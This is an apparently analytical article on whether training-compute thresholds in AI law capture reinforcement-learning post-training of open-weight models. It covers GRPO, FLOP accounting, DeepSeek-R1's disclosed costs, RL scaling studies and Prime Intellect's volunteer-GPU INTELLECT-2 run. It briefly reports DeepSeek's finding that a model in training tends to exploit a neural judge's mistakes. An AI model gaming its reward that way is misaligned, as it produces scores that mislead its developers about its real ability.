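# Distributed reinforcement learning on open-weight models and the limits of training-compute thresholds

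## What compute thresholds measure and what reinforcement learning costs

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into making an AI model, and several governments use it to decide which models to watch. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly a single addition or multiplication. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, estimates that Llama 3.1 405B, a language model Meta released in 2024, took about 3.8×10²⁵ FLOP to train on 16,384 specialized chips.

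A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that developers adjust until the model predicts text well. Most of this adjustment happens in pretraining, when software trains the model to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens. Post-training is everything afterwards, including supervised fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and the software reinforces the ones that score well. Some developers, including Meta and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba (the maker of Qwen), publish the finished parameters. Anyone can download such an open-weight model, run it, and continue post-training it. Lawmakers who set thresholds on the number of computing operations used in training had pretraining in mind. Post-training takes far less compute, and people outside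 the original developer may do it.

### Why lawmakers count operations

The European Union's AI Act presumes systemic risk in general-purpose models above 10²⁵ FLOP, and state laws in California and New York start at 10²⁶. Heim and Koessler (2024) give the fullest defence of such thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds*, which shares its title with the later European study. They start from scaling laws, which relate pretraining compute to a model's error in predicting text. More compute lowers the error, lower error tends to go with better performance on real tasks, and a more capable model can do more harm if someone misuses it or if many people come to depend on it. Each of these links is loose, and Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

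The case for using training compute as a threshold is mostly practical. A developer can calculate it before training from the size of the model and the amount of text, and will have done so anyway to plan the budget. A cloud company can check the figure against chip use without seeing code or data. With a given training method, a developer who cuts compute to stay under the threshold gets a weaker model. Larger runs also cost more. Heim and Koessler estimate chip rental at about $7 million for a run of 10²⁵ operations and about $70 million for 10²⁶, so a high threshold exempts universities and most start-ups.

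Because the proxy is crude, they want to use it only as an "initial filter". A model above the threshold would get closer scrutiny, including capability tests, and the results would determine which safeguards its developer needs. They compare this with the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires risk assessments for platforms with at least 45 million monthly users. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern models in use, also keeps thresholds as a pre-screen at the training stage, but notes that no existing regime imposes duties based on the compute used to run a model after training.

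This modest claim holds even if many models above the threshold are harmless, because later tests can clear them. Dangerous models below the threshold are a more serious problem for the claim, because they may never undergo those tests.

### The argument that later training escapes

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, examined this weakness in the autumn of 2024, in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*. Developers were already getting the same abilities from less compute. Eighteen months after GPT-4 appeared, models with 8 billion parameters matched the original on key benchmarks. Then OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train its o1 models to reason at length before answering, which suggested that small models could improve further. Ball thought SB 1047, a recently vetoed California bill aimed at the next generation of frontier models, would probably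 have covered neither of the two o1 models then available. He also worried that if developers can split training over many sites, evaders could learn from a rule that makes data centers identify their largest customers how small to make each piece. He thought the extreme case, with millions of people lending their home computers, was unlikely.

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes how a developer could avoid a threshold by building on an existing model. Suppose a developer owns Model A, which is below the threshold, and training a larger Model B from scratch would cross it. The developer can instead continue training Model A with additional compute that is also below the threshold, and may end up with a model as good as Model B. If the law does not add the two amounts of compute together, no duty applies. The EU's AI Act probably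 does add them, since its recitals count fine-tuning done before deployment. The 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, left the question open.

Adding fine-tuning compute to pretraining compute makes a difference only when the amount of fine-tuning is large. Pistillo and Villalobos report that fine-tuning typically uses less than 1% of the compute used in pretraining, and sometimes less than 0.01%, so the total barely changes. They were not very concerned about this, because they thought a little fine-tuning mostly adjusts abilities a model already has. But they mention one exception, a method that sharply improved results using 0.1% to 1% of the pretraining compute. Erben and colleagues cite another, in which fine-tuning on synthetic data raised the score of a 1.3-billion-parameter model from 45% to 68% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, using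 about 2% of its original compute. Both results are narrow, and improving at school arithmetic is very different from gaining a dangerous capability.

Still, they show why the European study treats post-training that uses little compute as a way for thresholds to fail altogether. If developers improved existing base models instead of pretraining new ones, Erben and colleagues argue, capabilities could advance while total compute hardly changed. Lowering the threshold would not help much, since it would cover many ordinary models without reliably catching the strong ones. In 2025 they saw no sign of this shift, citing the continued growth of the largest training runs. That growth reflects how the biggest companies spend their money, but it is little evidence of what a smaller group can do with a downloaded model.

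*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) considers a stricter regime, an international ban on training above a set compute threshold. According to the paper, the ban can work only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters to train and the models that developers can train below the threshold stay harmless. Reinforcement learning on a released model, with part of the work done on borrowed machines, makes both conditions harder to meet.

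Heim and Koessler accepted that post-training can improve a model as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute would, but they advised regulators to count only pretraining compute. They argued that scaling laws describe pretraining, that fine-tuning usually adds about 1% to the total (14% in the largest case they knew, leaving aside one small robotics model), and that downstream developers do it too often for anyone to keep re-measuring. They proposed accounting for post-training during testing, when evaluators should fine-tune the model themselves to bring out its best performance. That works as long as the evaluators' fine-tuning is about as good as anything an outsider will try later.

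Heim also co-wrote the 2025 European study, which instead recommends counting, by default, all computation that directly contributes to the deployed model's parameters, including the computation the model uses to generate material for its own training.

### One step of reinforcement learning

The reinforcement learning discussed here uses verifiable rewards, meaning that an automatic check scores each answer. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on its first widely known reasoning model, a mathematics answer earned 1 if it matched the reference solution and 0 otherwise, and code had to pass a set of test cases. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of the training questions because their correctness is hard to determine. It also avoided using a second neural network to judge reasoning tasks because it found that, in large-scale training, the model being trained tends to exploit the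 judge's mistakes.

DeepSeek's algorithm for this is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which it introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). A step begins with a batch of questions. For each question the current model writes a group of answers, with some randomness so that they differ. Each complete answer is a rollout. DeepSeekMath used 64 per question; DeepSeek-R1 used 16 for each of 32 questions, which makes 512 rollouts a step. The checker scores them all, and the algorithm converts each score r into an "advantage" A by comparing it with the rest of its group:

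A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

If 4 answers out of 16 are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The update then adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in the right answers more probable and those in the wrong answers less probable. If all 16 answers are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the scores contribute nothing to the update. Training therefore needs questions that the model answers correctly sometimes but not always.

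In full, the update tries to increase the following quantity, averaged over the tokens of all the answers:

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A) − β·KL

Here ρ is a token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the slightly older model that wrote the answer. Clipping ρ to a band around 1, with a width set by ε, removes the gain from changing the model very far based on one batch. KL measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy, and β sets how heavily that drift is penalized. Some versions, such as *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), omit the penalty.

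GRPO saves memory by using the group's average score as its baseline. PPO, an older algorithm, instead trains a second network, usually about as large as the first, to predict how well an answer will score. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), GRPO keeps two copies of the model in memory where PPO needs three, but developers often sample far more answers per question. This extra generation is the easiest part of the work to distribute to other machines.

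Generation can run on scattered machines because each needs only a copy of the weights and a question, works without waiting for the others, and sends back a small file. Updating the weights is harder to distribute because the machines must repeatedly combine their proposed changes to billions of parameters, which requires a far faster connection than ordinary internet.

### Counting the operations

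The standard formulas for compute, as Erben and colleagues give them, use the number of active parameters, P, and the number of tokens, D. Active parameters are those the model uses for a given token, which means all of them in a dense model but only some in a mixture-of-experts model. Running the model forward takes about 2P operations per token, since each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards to find how each parameter should change takes about 4P more. Training therefore takes about 6P operations per token, or about 6·P·D for all of pretraining. Generation only runs the model forward, so it takes about 2P per token.

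For example, a developer might pretrain a dense model with 32.5 billion parameters on 18 trillion tokens. Someone could then download it and run 500 steps of reinforcement learning, each with 4,096 rollouts of 10,000 tokens. That would produce about 2 million rollouts and 20.5 billion tokens.

| Stage | Operations per token | Tokens | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6P | 18 trillion | 3.5×10²⁴ |
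| Generating rollouts | 2P | 20.5 billion | 1.3×10²¹ |
| Updating on them | 6P | 20.5 billion | 4.0×10²¹ |

The reinforcement learning takes 5.3×10²¹ FLOP, about 0.15% of the pretraining compute, almost entirely because it uses far fewer tokens. At Heim and Koessler's rate of $7 million per 10²⁵ FLOP, the pretraining would cost around $2.5 million and the reinforcement learning about $3,700.

The second item, generation, would take more machine time than its operation count suggests, because it uses chips inefficiently. A model writes an answer one token after another, and the chip spends much of its time fetching parameters from memory instead of calculating. Generation accounts for only a quarter of the operations in the example run, but it can easily take most of the machine time. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a run on volunteers' hardware in which the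 machines that generated rollouts made up most of the computing power. Anyone who estimates compute from chip-hours and assumes the efficiency typical of pretraining would therefore count many operations that the rollout machines never performed.

The formulas also leave out attention, which relates each token to all the earlier ones and takes more compute per token as the text gets longer. Erben and colleagues found that for Llama 3.1 405B, a detailed calculation that included long texts came out only about 6% higher than the simple one. For the example run, the gap would be nearer 10% if the model has 64 layers and a width of 5,120, a plausible shape for its size.

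Extra forward passes are another omission. The drift penalty requires running the reference copy over every rollout, at 2P per token, and many implementations make another pass to recompute the probabilities used in ρ. Discarded rollouts also take compute to generate, but they aren't used in the update. Some are discarded because every answer in their group got the same score, and others because they arrive too late. Jaghouar and colleagues note that their system typically rejected rollouts from outdated weights.

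If the example includes both extra passes, one discarded rollout for each one kept, and 10% more compute for attention, the total roughly doubles to 1.0×10²² FLOP, or 0.3% of pretraining compute.

Neither figure is large enough to affect whether the model crosses a compute threshold. The starting model used about a third of the compute set by the EU's threshold, and a developer would have to repeat the example's reinforcement learning about 1,200 times to reach it, or about 630 times at the doubled compute figure. Even the inclusive accounting that Erben and colleagues propose would not normally require developers to track this reinforcement learning in detail, because it exempts operations that together make up less than 20% of total compute, unless a regulator specifically asks for them.

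## DeepSeek-R1 and later open models: the share of compute spent on reinforcement learning

The 500-step run above is hypothetical, and its share of a few tenths of a percent depends on the numbers assumed. DeepSeek has published the hours for a real run. Nature published a peer-reviewed version of *DeepSeek-R1* in September 2025. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the supplement disclosed for the first time that the training cost $294,000, on top of roughly $6 million for the base model.

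### R1's costs and gains

DeepSeek made two reasoning models from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, with no example solutions to imitate, and trained for 10,400 steps on 512 H800 chips (a version of Nvidia's H100 for the Chinese market). R1 went through four stages: fine-tuning on thousands of example solutions, reinforcement learning, fine-tuning on about 800,000 samples (most of them correct answers from an earlier version of the model), and a second round of reinforcement learning.

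The hours for V3 come from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Both papers assume a rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| V3 pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3 extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3 post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero reinforcement learning | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating R1's fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
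| R1 training | 41,000 | $82,000 |

The last three rows total 147,000 GPU-hours, or 5.3% of the 2.79 million that V3 took. This total excludes DeepSeek's trial runs on a 30-billion-parameter model, so $294,000 is closer to the cost of repeating the work from a published method than to the cost of developing that method.

The headline test was AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American high-school students. R1-Zero began at 15.6% on the 2024 problems and finished at 77.9%, and R1 reached 79.8%. The ordinary chat version of V3 scored 39.2%, but it makes a poor baseline, because DeepSeek had already trained it on reasoning from R1-series models. Leaked problems are unlikely to explain the gain. On China's 2024 high-school olympiad, which took place after V3's training data ends, R1-Zero scored 88.1% and V3 43.2%. (Whether the training added abilities or made old ones more reliable is a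 separate question, and the pass@k experiments address it.)

Some other subjects gained less. Between V3 and R1, the rating on Codeforces, a programming contest site, rose from 1,134 to 2,029, but the score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, rose only from 42.0% to 49.2%, and the score on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, from 24.9% to 30.1%. DeepSeek attributes the software result to not yet having applied reinforcement learning there at scale, because checking a repair takes so long.

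### Hours, dollars and operations

The 5% figure is a share of chip time, but compute thresholds are measured in operations. The conversion is easy for pretraining. At six operations per active parameter per token, 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens come to 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP. An H800 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision, so the chips averaged about 34% of their peak over the 2.66 million chip-hours of pretraining.

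Converting the reinforcement learning hours to FLOP requires assuming a utilization rate. The research group Epoch AI used 30% in *How far can reasoning models scale* when it converted Nvidia's GPU-hours for a similar model. At that rate, R1's 147,000 GPU-hours come to 1.6×10²³ FLOP, or 4.8% of pretraining compute, so the share hardly changes.

But 30% is probably much too high, judging by DeepSeek's published settings. R1-Zero produced 512 answers in each of 10,400 steps, or 5.3 million in total. Answers were limited to 32,768 tokens until step 8,200 and 65,536 after that, so the run cannot have generated more than about 211 billion tokens. Including the reference copy's pass, each token takes ten operations per active parameter, the count that *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses. If every answer had reached the limit, the total would be 7.8×10²² FLOP,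 or 2.4% of pretraining. If the answers averaged 10,000 tokens, which is more likely, it would be 2.0×10²² FLOP, or 0.6%, and the chips would have run at about 5% of peak. These totals omit attention, which is substantial for long answers, but even tripling the second figure leaves it below 2%, compared with R1-Zero's 3.8% share in hours.

*EngGPT2* (2026), the report on a much smaller open model, confirms the pattern with measurements. Average utilization was 21% in pretraining and "well below 10%" in post-training, partly because the chips often had to wait for one another. Post-training took about 4,000 hours, or 1.7% of the 235,000 spent on pretraining, and used less than 0.8% as many operations.

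Writers often describe GPU-hours as compute. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) gives R1-Zero's reinforcement learning as 3.75% of V3's "pre-training compute", but the figure is a ratio of GPU-hours. Cost is proportional to GPU-hours only when every chip rents at the same price. A coordinator who generates rollouts on old or idle machines uses more hours but pays less for each, and one who borrows the machines may pay nothing.

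Outside estimates can be off by more than any of this. Before DeepSeek disclosed its GPU hours, Epoch AI reported an estimate by its researcher Ege Erdil that R1's reinforcement learning took 6×10²³ FLOP, 2 trillion tokens and about $1 million, or about 20% of the cost of pretraining V3. The disclosed cost is less than a third of Erdil's estimate. The limits on answer length mean that even R1-Zero, the larger of the two runs, generated less than a quarter of the tokens he estimated. A regulator estimating the compute of an undisclosed run should expect errors of this size.

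### The share in other open models

DeepSeek spent 5,000 GPU-hours on post-training for V3 itself, 0.2% of the model's total training time. Such a small share was normal at the time. *mSFT* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning, estimates that all post-training accounted for 0.52% of the operations used to train the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, a family of fully open models, and 0.32% for the 32-billion-parameter version.

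After R1, Nvidia and Microsoft built strong reasoning models with even smaller shares of compute spent on reinforcement learning. Nvidia used 140,000 H100-hours of it for Llama-Nemotron Ultra, which Epoch AI converts to about 1.5×10²³ FLOP. That is nearly as many hours as R1 took, but only 0.4% of pretraining compute, because the starting model, Llama 3.1 405B, used about twelve times as much compute in pretraining as V3. Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning for only 90 reinforcement learning steps of 512 rollouts each. Guessing 10,000 tokens per rollout, Epoch AI estimates that this took 4×10¹⁹ FLOP, under 0.01% of pretraining compute. Both companies had first fine-tuned their models on reasoning written by other models, R1 in Nvidia's case and OpenAI's o3-mini in Microsoft's. Much of the learning therefore relied on other developers' compute, which these shares leave out.

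By contrast, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) attributes the weakness of open models on hard tasks partly to too little investment in post-training, and puts DeepSeek's own post-training budget at over 10% of the pretraining cost. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for six fields, including mathematics, programming and web search, each with large-scale reinforcement learning. The specialists then generated training data for the final model, which was trained for thousands more steps. If the 10% refers to V3's original pretraining, post-training took at least 266,000 H800 hours, nearly twice as many as R1 and R1-Zero took together. V3.2 also went through continued pretraining on 944 billion tokens to adapt it to a new form of attention. At six operations per active parameter per token, this took another 2.1×10²³ FLOP, more than R1's reinforcement learning by every estimate above except Erdil's.

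Reports from smaller developers in 2026 still show a low share of compute spent on reinforcement learning. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists 763 GPU-hours for a released run of 40 reinforcement learning steps, compared with about 35,000 for continued pretraining and 17,000 for supervised fine-tuning.

| Model | What the share covers | Share | Whose figure |
|---|---|---|---|
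| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | All post-training | 0.2% of GPU-hours | DeepSeek's hours |
| OLMo 2, 7B to 32B | All post-training | 0.5% to 0.3% of FLOP | Estimate in *mSFT* |
| DeepSeek-R1 with R1-Zero (2025) | Reinforcement learning, fine-tuning and its data | 5.3% of GPU-hours | DeepSeek's hours |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (2025) | Reinforcement learning | 0.4% of FLOP | Epoch AI's estimate from Nvidia's hours |
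| Phi-4-reasoning (2025) | Reinforcement learning | Under 0.01% of FLOP | Epoch AI's estimate from Microsoft's step counts |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) | All post-training | Over 10% of pretraining cost | DeepSeek's statement, without a breakdown |
| EngGPT2 (2026) | All post-training | 1.7% of pretraining GPU-hours | Developers' hours |
| Indic-first model (2026) | Reinforcement learning | 2.2% of continued-pretraining GPU-hours | Developers' hours |

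The rows are only roughly comparable because they mix units and training stages. Among DeepSeek's models, the figure rose clearly, from 0.2% to 5% to over 10% in about a year. The other rows don't show a trend.

Most of these figures also cover only the runs that worked. The Indic-first report states that its hours exclude tests, retries and discarded runs. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes the successor to OLMo 2, reports elapsed time because the developers considered a single dollar figure misleading. It says post-training took about nine days, during which they ran each stage several times to find good settings, because the theory of reinforcement learning is not developed enough to predict them. Evaluating the intermediate versions also took a noticeable share of the compute, since reasoning models write long answers. A law that counts only the operations that produced the released parameters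 would omit all of this additional compute.

### What more compute buys

A small share matters less if performance stops improving soon afterwards. Khatri and colleagues ran the most careful test of this, using over 400,000 GPU-hours. Most of their experiments trained a dense model with 8 billion parameters on a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems, with 1,000 problems held back for testing. A standard run used 80 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, 64 of them generating rollouts and only 16 updating the model. Every 100 steps the model answered each test problem 16 times, and the researchers fitted the average pass rate R to the compute C with an S-shaped curve:

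R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and A is the ceiling that the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. The researchers fitted the curve to the first half of a run, extended it, and then continued the run to check the forecast. With their final recipe, ScaleRL, the forecast was accurate up to 100,000 GPU-hours.

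| ScaleRL run | C_mid (GPU-hours) | B | Ceiling A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B model, standard settings | 2,542 | 1.92 | 0.610 |
| 8B model, answers up to 32,000 tokens | 11,272 | 1.89 | 0.645 |
| 8B model, larger batches | 10,909 | 1.70 | 0.645 |
| Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model | 4,242 | 1.65 | 0.710 |

The 100,000-hour run used the larger batches. According to the formula, it had made half its possible gain after 10,909 hours, 93% after 50,000 and 98% after 100,000, so the second 50,000 hours added only about 5 percentage points. Starting with a bigger model helped much more. Scout passed the small model's final score with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

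The ceiling depends on the recipe as well as the model. Calculating the model's last layer at higher numerical precision, which adds almost no operations, raised the ceiling of one early recipe from 0.52 to 0.61. When Khatri and colleagues rebuilt the published recipes of DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and MiniMax, all of them leveled off below ScaleRL or became unstable. Two people could therefore use the same number of operations on the same downloaded model and get clearly different results, which a FLOP threshold would not distinguish. However, the study's fits only describe performance on new problems from the same collection as the training problems, nearly all of them mathematics.

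*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that the plateau appears only late in training, beyond the reach of most runs with limited compute. It also compares the S-curve with a simpler law in which every doubling of compute adds the same number of points. Both fit the data almost perfectly. In mathematics, forecasts from either were reliable up to about twice the compute already used, but they were less reliable in coding and planning. A coordinator can therefore predict a little way ahead, but a regulator cannot infer the capability of a run ten times larger from a small one.

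In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimated from OpenAI's charts that a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised o1's score on AIME from about 33% to 66%. A hundredfold increase in the compute used to answer the questions raised it from 20% to 80%. At those rates, using ten times more compute for reinforcement learning improves the score about as much as using three times more compute per answer.

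That is a poor rate, and developers could sustain it only because they started from so little. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, increasing it tenfold raises total training compute by 9%. If it already equals pretraining, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4, a closed model, had reached this point in July 2025. A few months earlier, Epoch AI had forecast that if reasoning training kept growing tenfold every few months, it would catch up with the largest training runs in perhaps a year, then slow to the general pace of about fourfold a year. Ord concluded that the largest companies could perhaps make one more tenfold increase before further steps would greatly raise total compute. Reasoning models have improved greatly since then, and slopes from one mathematics contest, on charts without numbers on the compute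 axis, were a weak basis for a forecast.

Ord's argument is less discouraging than it sounds for a small group with a downloaded model, because the group starts at the stage where gains take little compute. This is most true of a model that has only been pretrained. If the releaser has already used 147,000 chip-hours for reinforcement learning, the next tenfold step takes about 1.5 million chip-hours.

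### Inference during training and at deployment

Reinforcement learning also changes how much compute a model uses after training. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) distinguishes two stages at which developers can use more compute for inference, meaning running a model. Inference during training produces material for a model to learn from, such as rollouts, while inference at deployment produces answers for users.

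According to Ord, inference during training counts as training compute under the EU's AI Act, so it raises the total measured against the threshold. But the Act's duties begin only when a developer puts the model on the European market, and a company could improve a model a long way internally before then. Inference at deployment does not count toward that total. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP could perform like one trained with 10²⁷ by using 10,000 times more inference per task.

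R1-Zero's rollouts were inference run during training, and they used perhaps 1% as many operations as pretraining. From them the model largely learned to write longer answers, with more checking and backtracking, which take more compute every time someone uses the model. In Ord's analysis of an early reasoning model, training gave a notable boost at a fixed answer length, but most of the gain came from being able to use answers about 30 times longer. Repeated sampling can improve results further. A majority vote over several answers raised R1-Zero's AIME score from 77.9% to 86.7%. A training-compute threshold counts the rollouts but not the compute later spent on longer answers and repeated sampling.

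Ord thinks the need for so much inference makes open-weight models somewhat less dangerous overall, because anyone who downloads one still needs the chips to run it at full strength. The exception is a user who needs only a few very good answers, for instance about a biological weapon, and has enough compute to run the model for a long time on each.

Ord would still keep thresholds, since large models also benefit from extra inference and the most capable models will probably remain those with the most compute. One option is to add a second, lower threshold, at perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP of pretraining, for models post-trained for long reasoning. R1 would exceed it. This would complicate the rule, and someone would have to decide which post-training counts. Ord also suggests testing capabilities directly, with a generous inference budget.

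### What would make the share large

Long agent tasks are the most likely cause. An agent working on software writes code, runs it, reads the output and tries again, so a single rollout can be many times longer than a mathematics answer. DeepSeek avoided training on such tasks at scale for R1, but for V3.2 it built over 1,800 task environments with 85,000 prompts. If the rollouts in the hypothetical 500-step run grew from 10,000 tokens to 200,000, the run's compute would rise from 0.15% to 3% of pretraining compute. With ordinary attention, rollouts of that length would roughly triple this figure to 9%. V3.2 avoids most of this increase by having each token attend to only 2,048 earlier ones. Chips also sit idle while the agent's software tests run, which lengthens training without adding operations.

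Hard problems take more compute because most of the sampled answers are wrong. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) counts 2R operations per parameter and token for sampling R answers before one is correct. The update adds six, so a problem that the model solves once in a hundred attempts takes 206 operations, compared with 8 for an easy one. At that rate, the 500-step run would need about 4% of pretraining compute. GRPO wastes less compute because it also learns from the wrong answers in any group that contains a right one. With 16 answers per group and a success rate of 1%, about 85% of groups contain no right answer, and each useful group takes about 2.4 times the normal compute.

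Tasks without an automatic check need a second model as judge. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) counts the judge's parameters in the compute for every rollout token, so a judge as large as the model being trained doubles the rollout compute. By the same paper's accounting, LoRA, a common way to save compute by training only a small add-on to the model, still uses at least 85% of the operations of a full update, because the frozen parameters have to take part in the calculation.

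Small starting models also raise the share, because a group with a fixed budget can generate far more rollouts with them. If the number of tokens stays the same, model size doesn't affect the share, since it multiplies the compute for pretraining and reinforcement learning alike. Khatri and colleagues gave their 8-billion-parameter model about as many chip-hours as DeepSeek gave R1-Zero, on newer chips. Small models can also perform well in some subjects. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the smaller of its two versions beat the previous best open model at mathematics and code when it reasoned at length, but stayed well behind the larger version on factual knowledge.

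Even a large share of reinforcement learning would not bring such a model to a threshold. Pretraining a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2×10²³ FLOP. Using ten times that for reinforcement learning would bring the total to 7.9×10²⁴ FLOP, still below the EU's threshold. If V3 were the starting model, reinforcement learning would need twice as much compute as pretraining for the total to reach that threshold.

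## INTELLECT-2: reinforcement learning on GPUs lent by volunteers

DeepSeek, Nvidia and Microsoft each trained their reasoning models on clusters that a single company controlled. In April 2025 the start-up Prime Intellect invited anyone with suitable hardware to help train a reasoning model. Over two weeks, contributors in many places generated rollouts for INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, and Prime Intellect used these rollouts to update the weights on its own cluster. Prime Intellect started from QwQ-32B, which Alibaba had already trained to reason.

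### How contributors and coordinator divided the work

A contributor first installed Prime Intellect's software, which checked the machine and registered it with a central server. At the launch, Jaghouar and colleagues said that a machine with four RTX 3090 gaming graphics cards was enough. Together, four of these cards have 96 GB of memory, which is enough to hold the model's 62 GB of weights.

Each round of training then went like this:

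1. The contributor's machine asked a server which round still lacked rollouts. A formula based on the machine's address picked the problems, so contributors could not choose easy ones.
2. The machine wrote answers to mathematics and programming problems, scored them by checking the result or running the code, and uploaded the file.
3. Prime Intellect's validators used a method called TOPLOC to compare a compact fingerprint of the model's internal calculations with their own recomputation, and expelled machines whose files failed.
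4. The training cluster collected 4,096 usable rollouts, 16 for each of 256 problems, and made eight updates with 512 rollouts each.
5. A system called SHARDCAST cut the new weights into pieces and sent them to contributors through relay servers. This took 14 minutes on average.

Contributors supplied answers and scores. Prime Intellect chose the starting model, the problems and the rewards, and made every change to the weights. The updates ran on a cluster that Prime Intellect trusted, although *ECHO-2* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the run as fully decentralized, with both generation and training spread over contributors' machines. The servers that handed out work were also centralized, which Jaghouar and colleagues list as a possible point of failure. A regulator could easily identify Prime Intellect as the party in charge, but it is less obvious who the compute used for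 rollouts should be attributed to.

There were also fewer contributors than the word "volunteers" suggests. Jaghouar and colleagues thank 18 by name or username, and at least two of the usernames appear to belong to members of their own team. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) counts more than 800 machines, so if the list of contributors is nearly complete, they ran more than 40 machines each on average. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in his newsletter, Import AI (2025), that successful runs of this kind might create a new type of player, "loose federations of organizations pooling compute", but INTELLECT-2 looked more like one company with outside suppliers.

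### Training on rollouts from older weights

Prime Intellect let the cluster train on rollouts from weights two rounds old, because waiting for rollouts from the latest weights would have left it idle for most of the run. In the main experiment, broadcasting the weights took 14 minutes, and contributors needed about 29 more to produce a full batch of verified rollouts. The cluster finished a round of updates in about 21 minutes, so it could complete two rounds in the roughly 43 minutes a batch took to come back.

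An old rollout is still useful because its score stays valid after the model changes. The probability that the model would write the same thing does change, and GRPO's ratio ρ can adjust for this if the trainer knows each token's probability when the rollout was generated. Jaghouar and colleagues found those probabilities numerically unstable, so they recomputed them with the cluster's own weights at the start of each round. As a result, ρ did not correct for the delay, and the cluster treated rollouts from two rounds earlier as if they were new.

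That works only if the weights barely change in two rounds, which was probably the case. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* that about 99% of weights stayed exactly the same after a single update when stored at 16-bit precision, the format in which contributors ran INTELLECT-2. This held even at a learning rate ten times Prime Intellect's.

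Before the run, Jaghouar and colleagues tested the effect of delay by repeating an earlier reinforcement learning experiment with rollouts up to four steps old. The reward rose just as it did with fresh rollouts. The model in this test had 1.5 billion parameters, a twentieth the size of QwQ-32B, and wrote answers of at most about 2,000 tokens.

Later experiments suggest where the limit lies. Song and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters and found that it learned normally with delays of up to six steps but broke down at eleven. The algorithm matters too. Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-3*, Prime Intellect's report on its next model, compared two algorithms at a delay of eight steps, and the reward collapsed under one of them. (A step can contain one update or several, so these numbers are only roughly comparable.)

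### Small gains on a model that could already reason

Jaghouar and colleagues tested the finished model against QwQ-32B on five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Subject | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 76.6 | 78.8 | +2.2 |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 64.8 | 64.9 | +0.1 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | Programming problems | 66.1 | 67.8 | +1.7 |
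| GPQA-Diamond | Advanced science questions | 66.3 | 66.8 | +0.5 |
| IFEval | Following explicit instructions | 83.4 | 81.5 | −1.9 |

These differences are very small. Each year's AIME has 30 problems, so 2.2 points is less than one problem. The drop in instruction following is nearly as large as the best gain, and Jaghouar and colleagues think it happened because they trained only on mathematics and code. INTELLECT-2's prompts also differed slightly by including a request to think for 10,000 tokens. The run's second aim was to teach the model to obey such requests, but this largely failed. The model came somewhat closer to the requested lengths during training but never learned to keep to them.

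The starting model explains much of this. Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-2 Release* (2025) says that broad gains were hard to get because Alibaba had already trained QwQ-32B extensively with reinforcement learning. QwQ-32B scored 76.6% on AIME 2024, almost exactly the score R1-Zero finished with after starting from 15.6% as a purely pretrained model. INTELLECT-2 therefore cannot show how much distributed reinforcement learning would improve a model that had only been pretrained, though the gain could be large.

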